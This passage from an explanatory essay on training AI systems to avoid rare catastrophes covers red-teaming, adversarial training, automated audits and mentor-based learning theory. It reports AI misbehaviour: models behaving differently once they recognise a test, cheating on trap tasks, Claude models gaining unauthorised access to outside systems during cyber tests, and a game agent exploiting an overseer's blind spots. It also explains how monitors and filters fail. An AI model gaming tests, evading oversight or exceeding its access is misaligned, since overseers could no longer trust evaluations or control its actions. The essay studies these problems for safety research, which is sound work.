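where $p$ is the true rate. Suppose harmful answers occur once in a million and the judge recognises all of them, but also flags one harmless answer in 10,000. The measured rate will be about 100 times too high, and a person would have to check the flagged answers to correct it. A judge that recognises none of the harmful answers will miss them all, however efficient the sampling is.

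The judge is most reliable when the text itself defines the failure. In one of Reichherzer and colleagues' tests, the model had to compare two secret codes without leaking information through the time it took, and a simple program could check whether it had used an insecure comparison. Many serious harms are harder to identify from the text. An answer might contain a subtle error in medical advice, or a plausible line of code that creates a weakness nobody will notice for a year. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that evades detection.

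Even a perfect judge of text does not observe what the text would cause. If a model gives dangerous wiring advice once in 10,000 answers and one reader in 1,000 follows it, the advice will be followed once in ten million answers. Sampling more answers can give a very precise estimate of how often the model gives the advice, but not of how often readers follow it or how many of those readers' houses would catch fire. Estimating those rates requires data on what readers do and what happens to them, and missing reports of these events were the original problem.

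For AI agents, the gap is wider because the model's next action depends on what happened after the last one. Angell and colleagues propose adding a simulated user for longer conversations, but they tested only single questions. Evaluating an agent that might delete a company's database would also require simulating the computer system, its backups and the people who might step in. If the simulation leaves out how a deletion becomes permanent, the estimate will include the delete command but not the permanent loss of data.

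## Can red-teaming and staged disasters supply the feedback?

Red-teaming can supply some of the missing failures by producing them on purpose, where they do little damage. A red team searches for inputs or situations that make a system fail, and developers can train the system on what the team finds. Developers learn from this that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in real use, and the training may leave other failures in place. Red-teaming is weakest for the worst catastrophes, because a staged disaster has to be safe and so differs from a real one.

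### A filter for fictional injuries

Adversarial training means attacking a model and then training it on the attacks that worked. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tried to reach extreme reliability this way, using a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. A second model, the classifier, estimated the chance that a character was injured in the new sentence and rejected it if the chance was too high. Any injury the classifier missed counted as a catastrophe.

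The researchers began with about 166,000 labelled snippets of fan fiction, a tenth of which contained a new injury. They then added about 19,000 snippets from three rounds of attacks. In the first round, contractors wrote injuries that the classifier failed to notice. In the second, an older language model, GPT-3, paraphrased many of these. In the third, the contractors used a tool that suggested wording changes. People labelled the results of every round.

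After this training, contractors took about twice as long to find a new failure. The average time rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it. Although the filter was strict enough to reject about a quarter of harmless sentences, raters liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones.

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. Among 100,033 random snippets, 2,447 contained an injury. The classifier missed 2 of these before the training and 2 after, and one version in between missed 3. These counts are too small to show much, since reliably detecting even a halving of the miss rate would take roughly two million labelled snippets. Ziegler and colleagues therefore also measured how long an attack takes.

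A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that the measures loosely match two ways a system could behave well in training and badly later. It might misbehave only after a clear sign that it was in real use, and attacks are a rough test for this. Or it might fail at random, so rarely that testers would probably never see it, and only a very large random sample would help.

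### Redwood's second look

Ziegler's team worked at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. A few months after the paper, Redwood's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* judged the work much more harshly and said the original announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced the random failure rate, and blatant failures remained. In about 40 minutes, a researcher produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the sentence through.

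Part of the explanation is that the contractors were told to get the classifier's score as low as possible while still describing an injury. They therefore wrote mostly borderline cases, such as a vague hint that someone's throat had been cut the day before. The training data contained few severe injuries that were disguised, so the classifier did not learn to catch them.

Redwood also suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to flag text with telltale signs of the contractors' examples. That would make further attacks of the same kind harder without making the classifier any better at detecting injuries elsewhere. Any system that developers train on failures they have found can similarly learn to recognise the test examples instead of the problem they were meant to expose.

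The project doesn't prove that adversarial training fails, because the models were small and the team retrained only once while collecting attacks with its best tool. Redwood suggested rewarding attackers for finding severe failures and retraining after many small batches, so that old tricks stop working and attackers have to find new ones.

It also made a more hopeful argument. The classifier often failed because it didn't recognise that a sentence described an injury, whereas the AI catastrophes that worry Redwood most would take great skill, such as breaking into a data centre and feeding false data to its operators. A system with that much skill should easily be able to avoid causing such a catastrophe, if training gives it the right incentives.

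### A list of failures is not a failure rate

Suppose a red team discovers that a coding agent always deletes the backups when the disk is full and the user has marked the task as urgent. The developer can now train against this failure, but the finding doesn't show how often it would happen in use, because that depends on how often the two conditions occur together. If the agent does a million tasks a day, it will delete backups 100 times a day if the combination comes up once in 10,000 tasks, but only about once every 100 days if it comes up once in 100 million.

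In general, the failure rate is

$$p = \sum_x D(x)\, f(x) ,$$

where $D(x)$ is how often situation $x$ arises in real use and $f(x)$ is the chance that the system fails in it. Red-teaming looks for situations where $f(x)$ is high. It provides no information about $D(x)$, so a developer who wants a rate has to get that from somewhere else, usually a sample of real use, and reweight the results as in the statistical estimates of rare failures.

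The share of red-team attacks that succeed depends on who is attacking, so it doesn't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that error rates on its hardest safety tests don't represent average use, because OpenAI built those tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly.

When real people look for weaknesses, $D(x)$ also changes in response to the system. The number of attempts then matters a lot. Some automated attacks hide malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of one set of these attacks, up from 96.23%. But if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of working, 100 attempts would have a 19% chance of at least one success. In its tests of longer conversations, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt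 up to a set number.

A red team also cannot tell directly how many failures it has missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two red teams could do something similar. If one team finds 30 failures, the other finds 20, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 10 = 60. The teams have found 40 between them, so about 20 remain. This assumes that the teams search independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. If the teams have the same habits, they will find and miss many of the same failures, and the estimate will be too low.

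Developers can check whether training has fixed more than the listed failures by using attacks that played no part in training. In OpenAI's tests with fixed prompts, half of the prompts came from an automated attacker that had supplied no training data. Astra still refused most of the harmful requests, and it also improved against conversational attackers quite unlike those used in training. These results are better evidence of general robustness than repeating old attacks would provide. But such tests can't reveal a kind of failure that none of the attackers produces. After release, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

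### Audits run by other models

A contractor takes 13 minutes or more to find each failure, and paying for that time limits how much anyone can search, so developers now use AI models as the red team. In an automated audit, one model plays the user, sets up the environment, and tries to draw bad behaviour out of the model under test. Other models then score the transcript. Anthropic tested version 2.0 of its auditing tool, Petri, on ten models, using two models as auditors and three as judges.

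Companies use the results as evidence when they release a model. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Such comparisons are useful because both models face similar scenarios. But as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) notes, a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it", and the level found depends on which scenarios the auditors chose and what the judges could recognise.

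### A staged disaster has to be safe

*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes, expresses the wish that AI safety could be tested the way carmakers test cars, by crashing them into walls, because a test crash gives a pretty good idea of what would happen in a real one. A staged AI disaster has to leave out the system's power to cause real harm. Nobody should give an untested model control of a power grid to see whether it causes a blackout, so testers give it a simulated grid instead. A deployed system, however, is useful only if it can affect real things.

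Even a carefully designed test differs from deployment in at least one way, because bad actions in the test do no real harm. A sufficiently capable model might detect this difference and behave well in tests but badly in deployment. Making the test more realistic makes the difference harder to detect, but removing it entirely would make the test as dangerous as deployment.

Cold Takes compares this to the Volkswagen scandal. In 2015 US regulators found that the company had programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Independent testers could expose this by measuring cars on the road, but nobody can safely test an AI system by giving it a real opportunity to take power from people.

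The argument is about what tests can rule out, and isn't evidence that any current model behaves this way. It also matters little for mild failures, because tests have to differ more from reality as the behaviour gets more harmful. A test of whether a chatbot flatters its users can be identical to a real conversation, since a little flattery does no lasting damage.

A model could behave well in every test and still cause a disaster in real use, even if it can't always tell when it is being tested. It would only need to recognise a few real opportunities that no tester could have staged. If a system runs a billion times, some of those runs will probably look more real than any of 10,000 tests, and good behaviour in the tests is weak evidence of how the system will behave in those runs.

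### Tests with real consequences

Sometimes the test itself is unsafe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, then discovered in August that this search had missed some relevant transcripts, including the fourth case. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

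In another test, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on and asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the task was a hacking exercise and the safeguards that ship with Anthropic's general-release models were off.

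These accidents supplied feedback that a sealed simulation could not have, and Anthropic cites such incidents as the reason for the higher misalignment rating in its August report. They also point to a danger opposite to Volkswagen's. If a model takes more liberties when it thinks a situation is only an exercise, it is dangerous in a real situation that looks like one.

### Measuring whether models recognise tests

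Before releasing a model, developers would like to know how well it can tell tests from real use. They can't find out by comparing its behaviour in both, because it hasn't yet been in real use. A mock deployment doesn't solve this, because it is also a test. A model could correctly label both the mock deployment and the ordinary test as tests, and still behave differently after release.

Researchers can instead look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test, using a probe, which is a simple detector trained on the model's internal activity. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to separate test prompts from deployment prompts, and the probes also worked on real-world examples of each. They classified current tests for deception as test-like, so those tests may already look artificial to models. However, Llama was already in public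 use. For a new model, nobody can confirm that a probe will work in deployment until they have data from deployment.

The simplest sign that a model has recognized a test is that it mentions the test. In October 2025, *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told its testers it suspected a test. The same month, Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's explanation for not publishing full results from some of its most extreme staged scenarios, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had opportunities to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The model had often identified all three as tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real emergency.

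Filtering the training data may not prevent this. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a small training run for which researchers had removed every example that mentioned being tested. Mentions of tests still increased during training.

Newer models recognise tests more often, including when they don't mention it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity, although the effects on its behaviour so far were modest. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic had an investigator review each audit transcript using tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that recognising a test influenced a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports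 that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored that high, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed the possibility that models recognised tests more often than the company believed.

### Does recognising a test improve behaviour?

Models don't always behave better when they notice a test, so developers can't treat every test result as a best case. Some evidence suggests that they sometimes do, however. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%.

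Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models across peralice's set of tasks designed as traps, but it still cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with an accidental flaw. We would expect this pattern if the model had become better at recognising traps but not much more honest. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study of agents that ran into warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models handled these situations worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, and stating the correct purpose had the opposite effect from stating a wrong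 one. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the wrong purpose.

Other experiments fit this explanation. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with a request 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the request as a test of ability than when it treated the request as a test of the model's boundaries. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* rewrote 371 role-playing prompts to look more like real use and found about 25% less deception. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* recounts research at Google DeepMind in which Gemini took more unethical actions when it read a scenario as a puzzle to solve.

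So a test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and the direction may depend on what the model takes the test to be about. This is why cheema objects that Anthropic published the 43% figure without estimating how recognising the test changed the model's behaviour. Suppose an audit found bad behaviour in 2% of transcripts, and recognition had affected 43% of all transcripts. If the affected transcripts would otherwise have had the same rate of bad behaviour as the rest, and recognition hid all of it, the true rate would be about 3.5%. With no assumption about the effect, the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 45%.

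### Partial answers

More realistic tests narrow the gap between testing and real use. Anthropic rewrote Petri's less plausible scenarios and added a classifier that checks for realism, and both changes made models recognise the tests less often. These changes remove clues the developers know about, but models may be able to use others.

Developers can also build tests from real work. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the previous model. Because the tasks came from real use, results like these are closer to a failure rate than red-team results are. But if a type of failure never appeared in 54,000 tasks, the upper bound on its rate would still be about one in 18,000. Replayed tasks also include only the opportunities for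 harm that came up in past work. A more capable model may get more dangerous work, and it may take actions whose results nobody recorded.

Another idea is to keep information about tests away from models. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests removing descriptions of specific tests and oversight methods from the text that models first learn from, but says the case still rests heavily on intuition. Developers can also try to suppress the model's internal recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* includes this method in its survey of remedies. The Qwen results suggest some caution, because suppression that leaves mostly one kind of suspicion could itself change how often the model complies.

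Mock deployments can still help indirectly. A developer could build a mock test and a mock deployment that are easier to tell apart than the real ones. If the model can't distinguish even those, that is evidence that it can't distinguish the real ones either. But to know that the mock pair is easier, the developer has to know which clues separate real tests from real deployments, and one overlooked clue would undermine the argument.

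Some researchers propose using people for this instead of an untrusted model. Red-teamers, with help from trusted AI tools, would work in a mock test and a mock deployment and try to tell which was which. In the mock deployment, they really could run code on a cluster and use the internet. The new model wouldn't get this dangerous access, because people would take all the actions. The developer would then train a classifier on transcripts of their work, since a model may notice patterns in text that people miss. If neither the people nor the classifier could tell the settings apart, a model of roughly expert human ability probably couldn't either.

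A cheaper version might train the classifier only on the opening prompts, or on transcripts from an already public model. Such versions can expose an obviously artificial test, but passing them proves little. The full exercise would be expensive, and the limit it sets holds only if people explore as well as the model would. A model might use clues in the text to decide where to look next, while the classifier sees only what the people chose to explore. If a system were far more capable than the red team, the team's failure to spot the difference would be little evidence that the system couldn't.

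## Can a system avoid a catastrophe it has never experienced?

A system can avoid a catastrophe it has never experienced if it gets the missing knowledge from another source. The most common proposal is a mentor, a person or trusted program that the system can ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, such a system can stay nearly as safe as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. However, it inherits the mentor's blind spots, which may include a catastrophe that nobody has seen.

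### When missing feedback does little harm

Many systems don't need a mentor, because a missing outcome barely changes a value estimate if it is rare and no worse than watching a bad film.

AI safety researchers call a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much. People then care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the system makes a mistake, the record of it survives and retraining corrects it.

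The formal version compares the system with an ideal one that makes the decisions its designers would want. Up to a constant factor, the total loss should grow no faster than

$$\rho\, k \sqrt{T} .$$

Here $T$ is the number of decisions and $\rho$ is the most that any single decision can change the total value, assuming ideal decisions afterwards. The delay $k$ is the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from an outcome. If a bad decision costs at most 1 cent, the delay is 100 decisions, and the system makes a million decisions, the formula gives \$1,000, or a tenth of a cent per decision. For 100 million decisions, it gives a hundredth of a cent each.

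The product $\rho k$ is roughly the damage the system can do before anyone retrains it. If one decision could destroy everything of value, $\rho$ would be as large as the total value at stake, and the bound would hold even if the system destroyed everything on the first day.

Even when each decision has low stakes, a system could make the world worse through thousands of small changes that nobody understands. Retraining helps only if people can tell which decisions were bad. The √T rate has been proved only for simple models and is a plausible guess for neural networks.

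### An oracle for catastrophes

In high-stakes settings, developers need to train against catastrophes before they happen. *Learning with catastrophes* (paulfchristiano, 2019) assumes that developers have an oracle, such as a quality analyst, who can judge whether a transcript of a system's observations and actions is catastrophic. The oracle can also judge invented transcripts, so training can begin before the system's first real episode.

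In principle, a system can learn to avoid a catastrophe it has never experienced in a real episode. Before each such episode, developers run the system in every possible environment, add any catastrophic transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and start again. They stop when no environment produces a catastrophe, a point that a competent learner will eventually reach.

There are too many possible environments to check them all. A system that receives one of ten possible observations at each of 20 steps could encounter 10²⁰ different sequences, and checking a billion of them every second would take about 3,200 years. Adversarial training instead uses an attacker to look for the worst cases, but the attacker may miss some.

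A human oracle may also approve a powerful system's harmful action because it looks inoffensive. For such systems, paulfchristiano suggests using a team of people and AI tools more competent than the system being trained as the oracle. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah adds that some environments will produce a disaster whatever the system does. The oracle therefore has to ask whether the system could have known better, which limits the method to catastrophes someone could have foreseen.

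### Why ordinary guarantees assume recoverable mistakes

Theorists usually judge a learner by its regret, which is the reward it loses compared with a better policy. They want the average regret per step to shrink towards zero as the learner gains experience.

A system cannot always avoid a catastrophe it has never experienced. Kosoy (2019) gives a simple example in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a robot has two buttons. One gives it a point every time, and the other puts it in a state, which Kosoy calls a trap, where it never earns another point. If the robot has no information about which button is which, no learning method can reliably pick the right one.

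Most guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that someone resets the robot after each episode. Others compare the robot only with the best policy from its current state. A trapped robot then accumulates no further regret, because no policy could earn more from there.

These assumptions allow learners to try everything. If a robot chooses at random among ten actions on 1% of its steps, it has more than a 99% chance of trying any given action within 5,000 steps. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a more general result from *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020): a learner that is sure to become optimal in every environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

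Good records can at least help a system avoid repeating a catastrophe. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes a group of agents that store each catastrophic action in a shared table, so that the others can avoid one agent's mistake. But one agent still has to make the mistake first, and someone has to work out which action caused the catastrophe.

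### Survival with a mentor to ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that doesn't have to make the mistake first. At each step it sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the chance of getting through step $t$ without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The chance of surviving all $T$ steps is therefore

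$$\mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \dots \times \mu_T .$$

Small risks add up quickly, so a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 steps requires about 99.999% at each step.

The learner never observes these payoffs, because in real life we see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The mentor's answers are its only feedback, so the method needs no catastrophes in its data. Plaut and colleagues want the gap between the mentor's chance of survival and the learner's to shrink towards zero as $T$ grows, and they want the share of steps on which the learner asks the mentor to do the same.

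A system that asks a mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps provably cannot avoid catastrophe in every environment. Even if the mentor is perfectly safe, in some environments any such system will almost certainly cause a catastrophe in the long run.

Suppose the possible situations fall into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin flip decided which of two actions is safe in each. The wrong action causes a catastrophe at most once in 20,000 tries. Over a million steps, a learner that asks 1,000 questions will have no information about at least 9,000 sections. It will guess wrong about 450,000 times, so although each mistake is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, the learner's chance of survival will be well below one in 10,000.

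### What makes asking work

The positive result needs two assumptions. One is that similar situations have similar safe actions. If $x$ and $x'$ are two situations and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

$$\left| \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x')) \right| \le L\, \lVert x - x' \rVert ,$$

where the right-hand side is the distance between the situations times a constant $L$. Borrowing the mentor's answer from a nearby situation can therefore cost only a little safety.

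The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A common measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes at 20 metres but not at 10. In the coin-flip example, the dimension grows with the number of sections. For classes with a finite VC dimension, the theorem also requires that new situations don't concentrate too heavily in a few places. It doesn't require this if the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, is finite.

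Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves both aims. Suppose a warehouse vehicle has three candidate rules: brake for obstacles closer than 10, 20 or 30 metres. The mentor uses 20, but the vehicle doesn't have this information. At each step, it draws one of the rules at random. If it has no recorded case with the action that rule gives, at a distance within 3 metres of the current one, it asks the mentor and records the answer.

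| Obstacle | Drawn rule's action | Nearest case with that action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | Continue | None | Asks; the mentor continues |
| 48 m | Continue | 50 m | Continues |
| 21 m | Continue | 50 m | Asks; the mentor continues |
| 19 m | Continue | 21 m | Continues |
| 12 m | Continue | 21 m | Asks; the mentor brakes |

At 19 metres the vehicle mistakenly continues when the mentor would have braked. But this distance differs from the recorded case by only 2 metres, so if $L$ is 0.001 per metre, the mistake lowers the chance of survival by at most 0.002. At 12 metres, continuing could be much worse, and the vehicle asks the mentor instead.

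The vehicle also occasionally asks the mentor at random times, and it becomes less likely to draw any rule that conflicted with the mentor's answers. Its mistakes therefore become rarer, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. For longer runs the algorithm uses a distance smaller than 3 metres, so the total risk can shrink even as the number of steps grows.

### From survival to reward

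A vehicle that never moves is safe but useless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to learners that should also earn reward, in environments with traps, no resets and an unlimited number of states. The paper measures regret by running the mentor and the learner separately from the same starting state. If the learner falls into a trap that the mentor avoids, the learner keeps losing reward for the rest of the run.

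The learner can use essentially the same algorithm. Plaut and colleagues split its lost reward into two parts, one from reaching worse states than the mentor and one from choosing worse actions there. The earlier guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies the similarity assumption, so they can apply it to functions that count moving into worse states as the harm to avoid. If the learner's per-step payoffs fall short of the mentor's by at most $R$ in total, then

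$$\text{lost reward} \le (T+1)\, R .$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, an average shortfall of 0.01 per step over a million steps means losing at most about 10,000 of a possible million points. Plaut and colleagues say their result may be the first formal proof that a learner can earn high reward while becoming self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment without resets.

They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the number of questions grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, a million steps would need about 32,000 questions when $n$ is 1 but about 530,000 when $n$ is 10. The corresponding bounds on $R$ are about 0.03 and 0.53, so the guarantee is nearly useless with only ten numbers. Starting with a set of recorded examples could improve this a lot.

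The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of similarity. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which would normally carry about the same cancer risk. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to treat the two spots as very different. Whoever builds or trains the measure therefore needs to know something about where the danger changes abruptly, and the data may not include that information.

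### Do real systems ask at the right time?

So far, experiments have been less encouraging than the theorems. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes tests with CoinRun, a video game where an agent must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and continued to the right wall.

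The researchers then let the agent hand control to an expert. Some standard methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random. In one of the two best methods, the agent asked with a fixed probability at every step, which worked because an agent that has played for a long time has probably missed the coin. This method would not help if pursuing the wrong goal were fatal. Moving the coin is also a subtle change, and real warning signs could be subtler.

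Language models did better at a related task. Plaut's group gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with tools such as web browsers, and told the models to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences. With this instruction, average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and average helpfulness fell by 0.03 on the same scale. However, another language model assigned the scores, and the experiment didn't test whether a general reminder about safety would have worked as well.

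Both experiments assume a cooperative system. Plaut accepts that a misaligned system would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He intends the approach as part of training rather than as a way to catch such a system.

### A human who blocks dangerous actions

A person can also watch the system and step in without waiting to be asked. Saunders and colleagues tried this with the Atari games Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner. The Pong test was the experiment in which continued training made the agent relapse. In Space Invaders, the catastrophe was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was dying on the first level.

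For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the researcher replaced it with a safe one and penalized the agent. The team then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions and take over from the researcher.

Agents with oversight caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, while agents without it caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for seeking out the catastrophe. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

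The Road Runner agent could score more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeated the easy first level. An early version of the Blocker worked until the agent had played about 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait in the top right corner for its enemy, the Coyote, to kill it there, in a position that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. Correcting mistakes in the labels took 20 minutes and cut the death rate by a factor of 20. A trained overseer can therefore fail in situations unlike its training examples, as any other learner can, and an agent that benefits from those failures will tend to find them.

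The cost of human labour is a bigger obstacle. In Pong, the Blocker needed about 120 examples of attempted catastrophes, the agent attempted one in every 166 observations, and each observation took the human 0.8 seconds:

$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 16{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or a little over four hours. An agent that had already learned to avoid the catastrophe would attempt it about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a larger game with deadly ledges in many rooms, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year. The safer the agent, the longer a person has to watch it to learn what its rare failures look like.

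The researchers also made the overseer's task easier by choosing catastrophes that a player could avoid at the last moment, so the overseer only had to notice when one was about to happen. If the fatal mistake comes hundreds of steps before the harm, the overseer needs a much deeper understanding of the environment.

### Bayesian caution

A learner could instead treat anything unprecedented as dangerous. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers many possible models of the world and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule. A "95% pessimistic" agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches 95%, then picks the policy whose worst outcome under any of those models is best. It defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better. This resembles pessimism over a fixed log,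 except that the agent can get new information by deferring.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause a given event, even if its designers could not have described the event in advance. For example, if nobody has ever drained a reactor's cooling tank, the agent probably won't drain it unless its mentor does so first.

Ebtekar and Cohen have a simpler design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model of the world also allows a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is now a large number. If the agent assigns a chance $q$ to receiving $-L$ forever, the most it can expect is

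$$1 - (L+1)\,q ,$$

and it hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. With $L$ at 1,000, a suspected 0.2% chance of disaster is enough. After a long run of good rewards the agent has little left to gain from novelty and a lot to lose, which is why they call the design "golden handcuffs".

Neither agent is practical to compute, and the golden-handcuffs design isn't computable at all. Guaranteeing that the agent never causes an event first requires doubling $L$ for every extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event. The agent also can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve an unprecedented success beyond its mentors.

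In Kosoy's setting, the learner can outperform its advisor. If the advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action, the learner can approach the best possible performance while asking for advice only occasionally. The proof assumes a finite number of states and a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one.

### When the mentor has never seen the catastrophe

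These guarantees provide little protection if the mentor is unsafe. Suppose the mentor regularly takes the risky action from earlier, which ends in catastrophe once in 1,000 times. After 500 uses, there is a 61% chance that nothing has gone wrong, in which case the mentor would honestly recommend the action. A learner that copies the mentor exactly has no regret, because regret is measured against what the mentor would do. But if a company runs the learner 1,000 times a day, the learner will cause an average of about one catastrophe a day while still meeting the theorem's guarantee. It inherits the survivorship bias in the mentor's experience, which is the same bias a log has.

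Plaut and colleagues respond that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. This is sensible advice, but a developer might not be able to tell whether a mentor is safe from a new kind of catastrophe or has just been lucky.

An inexperienced mentor can still help, because people can sometimes act safely without recognising the danger. A laboratory worker who has never seen an explosion may still keep two chemicals on separate shelves out of habit, and a learner that copies the habit gets the same protection. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their mentors only have to know a safe action, whereas a human who blocks actions has to recognise each catastrophe in advance. Cohen and Hutter likewise warn that a mentor may not recognise a disastrous sequence of actions, even one too complicated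 for the mentor to stumble into. It is therefore safer to ask a mentor what they would do than to ask them whether a plan is safe.

A mentor's habits help less if the learner has already created a situation the mentor would never have reached. A careful engineer who takes over halfway through an AI agent's rewrite of a power grid's control software may have no safe routine to follow. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that each mentor starts from the results of other policies' earlier actions, and say researchers need to study whether mentors can stay safe in those conditions.

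People can also reason about dangers that nobody has experienced. Saunders and colleagues note that chemists avoid exposure to some chemicals that no human has been exposed to. A mentor with a good theory can therefore supply knowledge that isn't in any log, although a theory can be wrong about a new danger.

A learner without a mentor can decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a system that can either follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining is always worth 0 and reveals nothing. Acting is worth at most 1 but can be arbitrarily bad. They assume that acting is beneficial in a fully familiar situation and that its value changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance from that situation. If that amount is 3, acting at a distance of 2 is worth at least −6. The system can therefore experiment close to what is familiar, where any mistake is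 tolerable, and abstain elsewhere. If each situation is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, the system's average regret shrinks to zero.

Liaw and Plaut also prove that if every situation is very unfamiliar, a system can do no better than always abstain, because it can't find out whether acting is beneficial without risking an enormous loss. Avoiding catastrophes this way also requires a safe way to abstain. A chatbot can refuse to answer, but a car on a motorway can't stop steering, and its designers would have to know that pulling over is safe before the car needs to do it.

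## How much can survivable failures teach about fatal ones?

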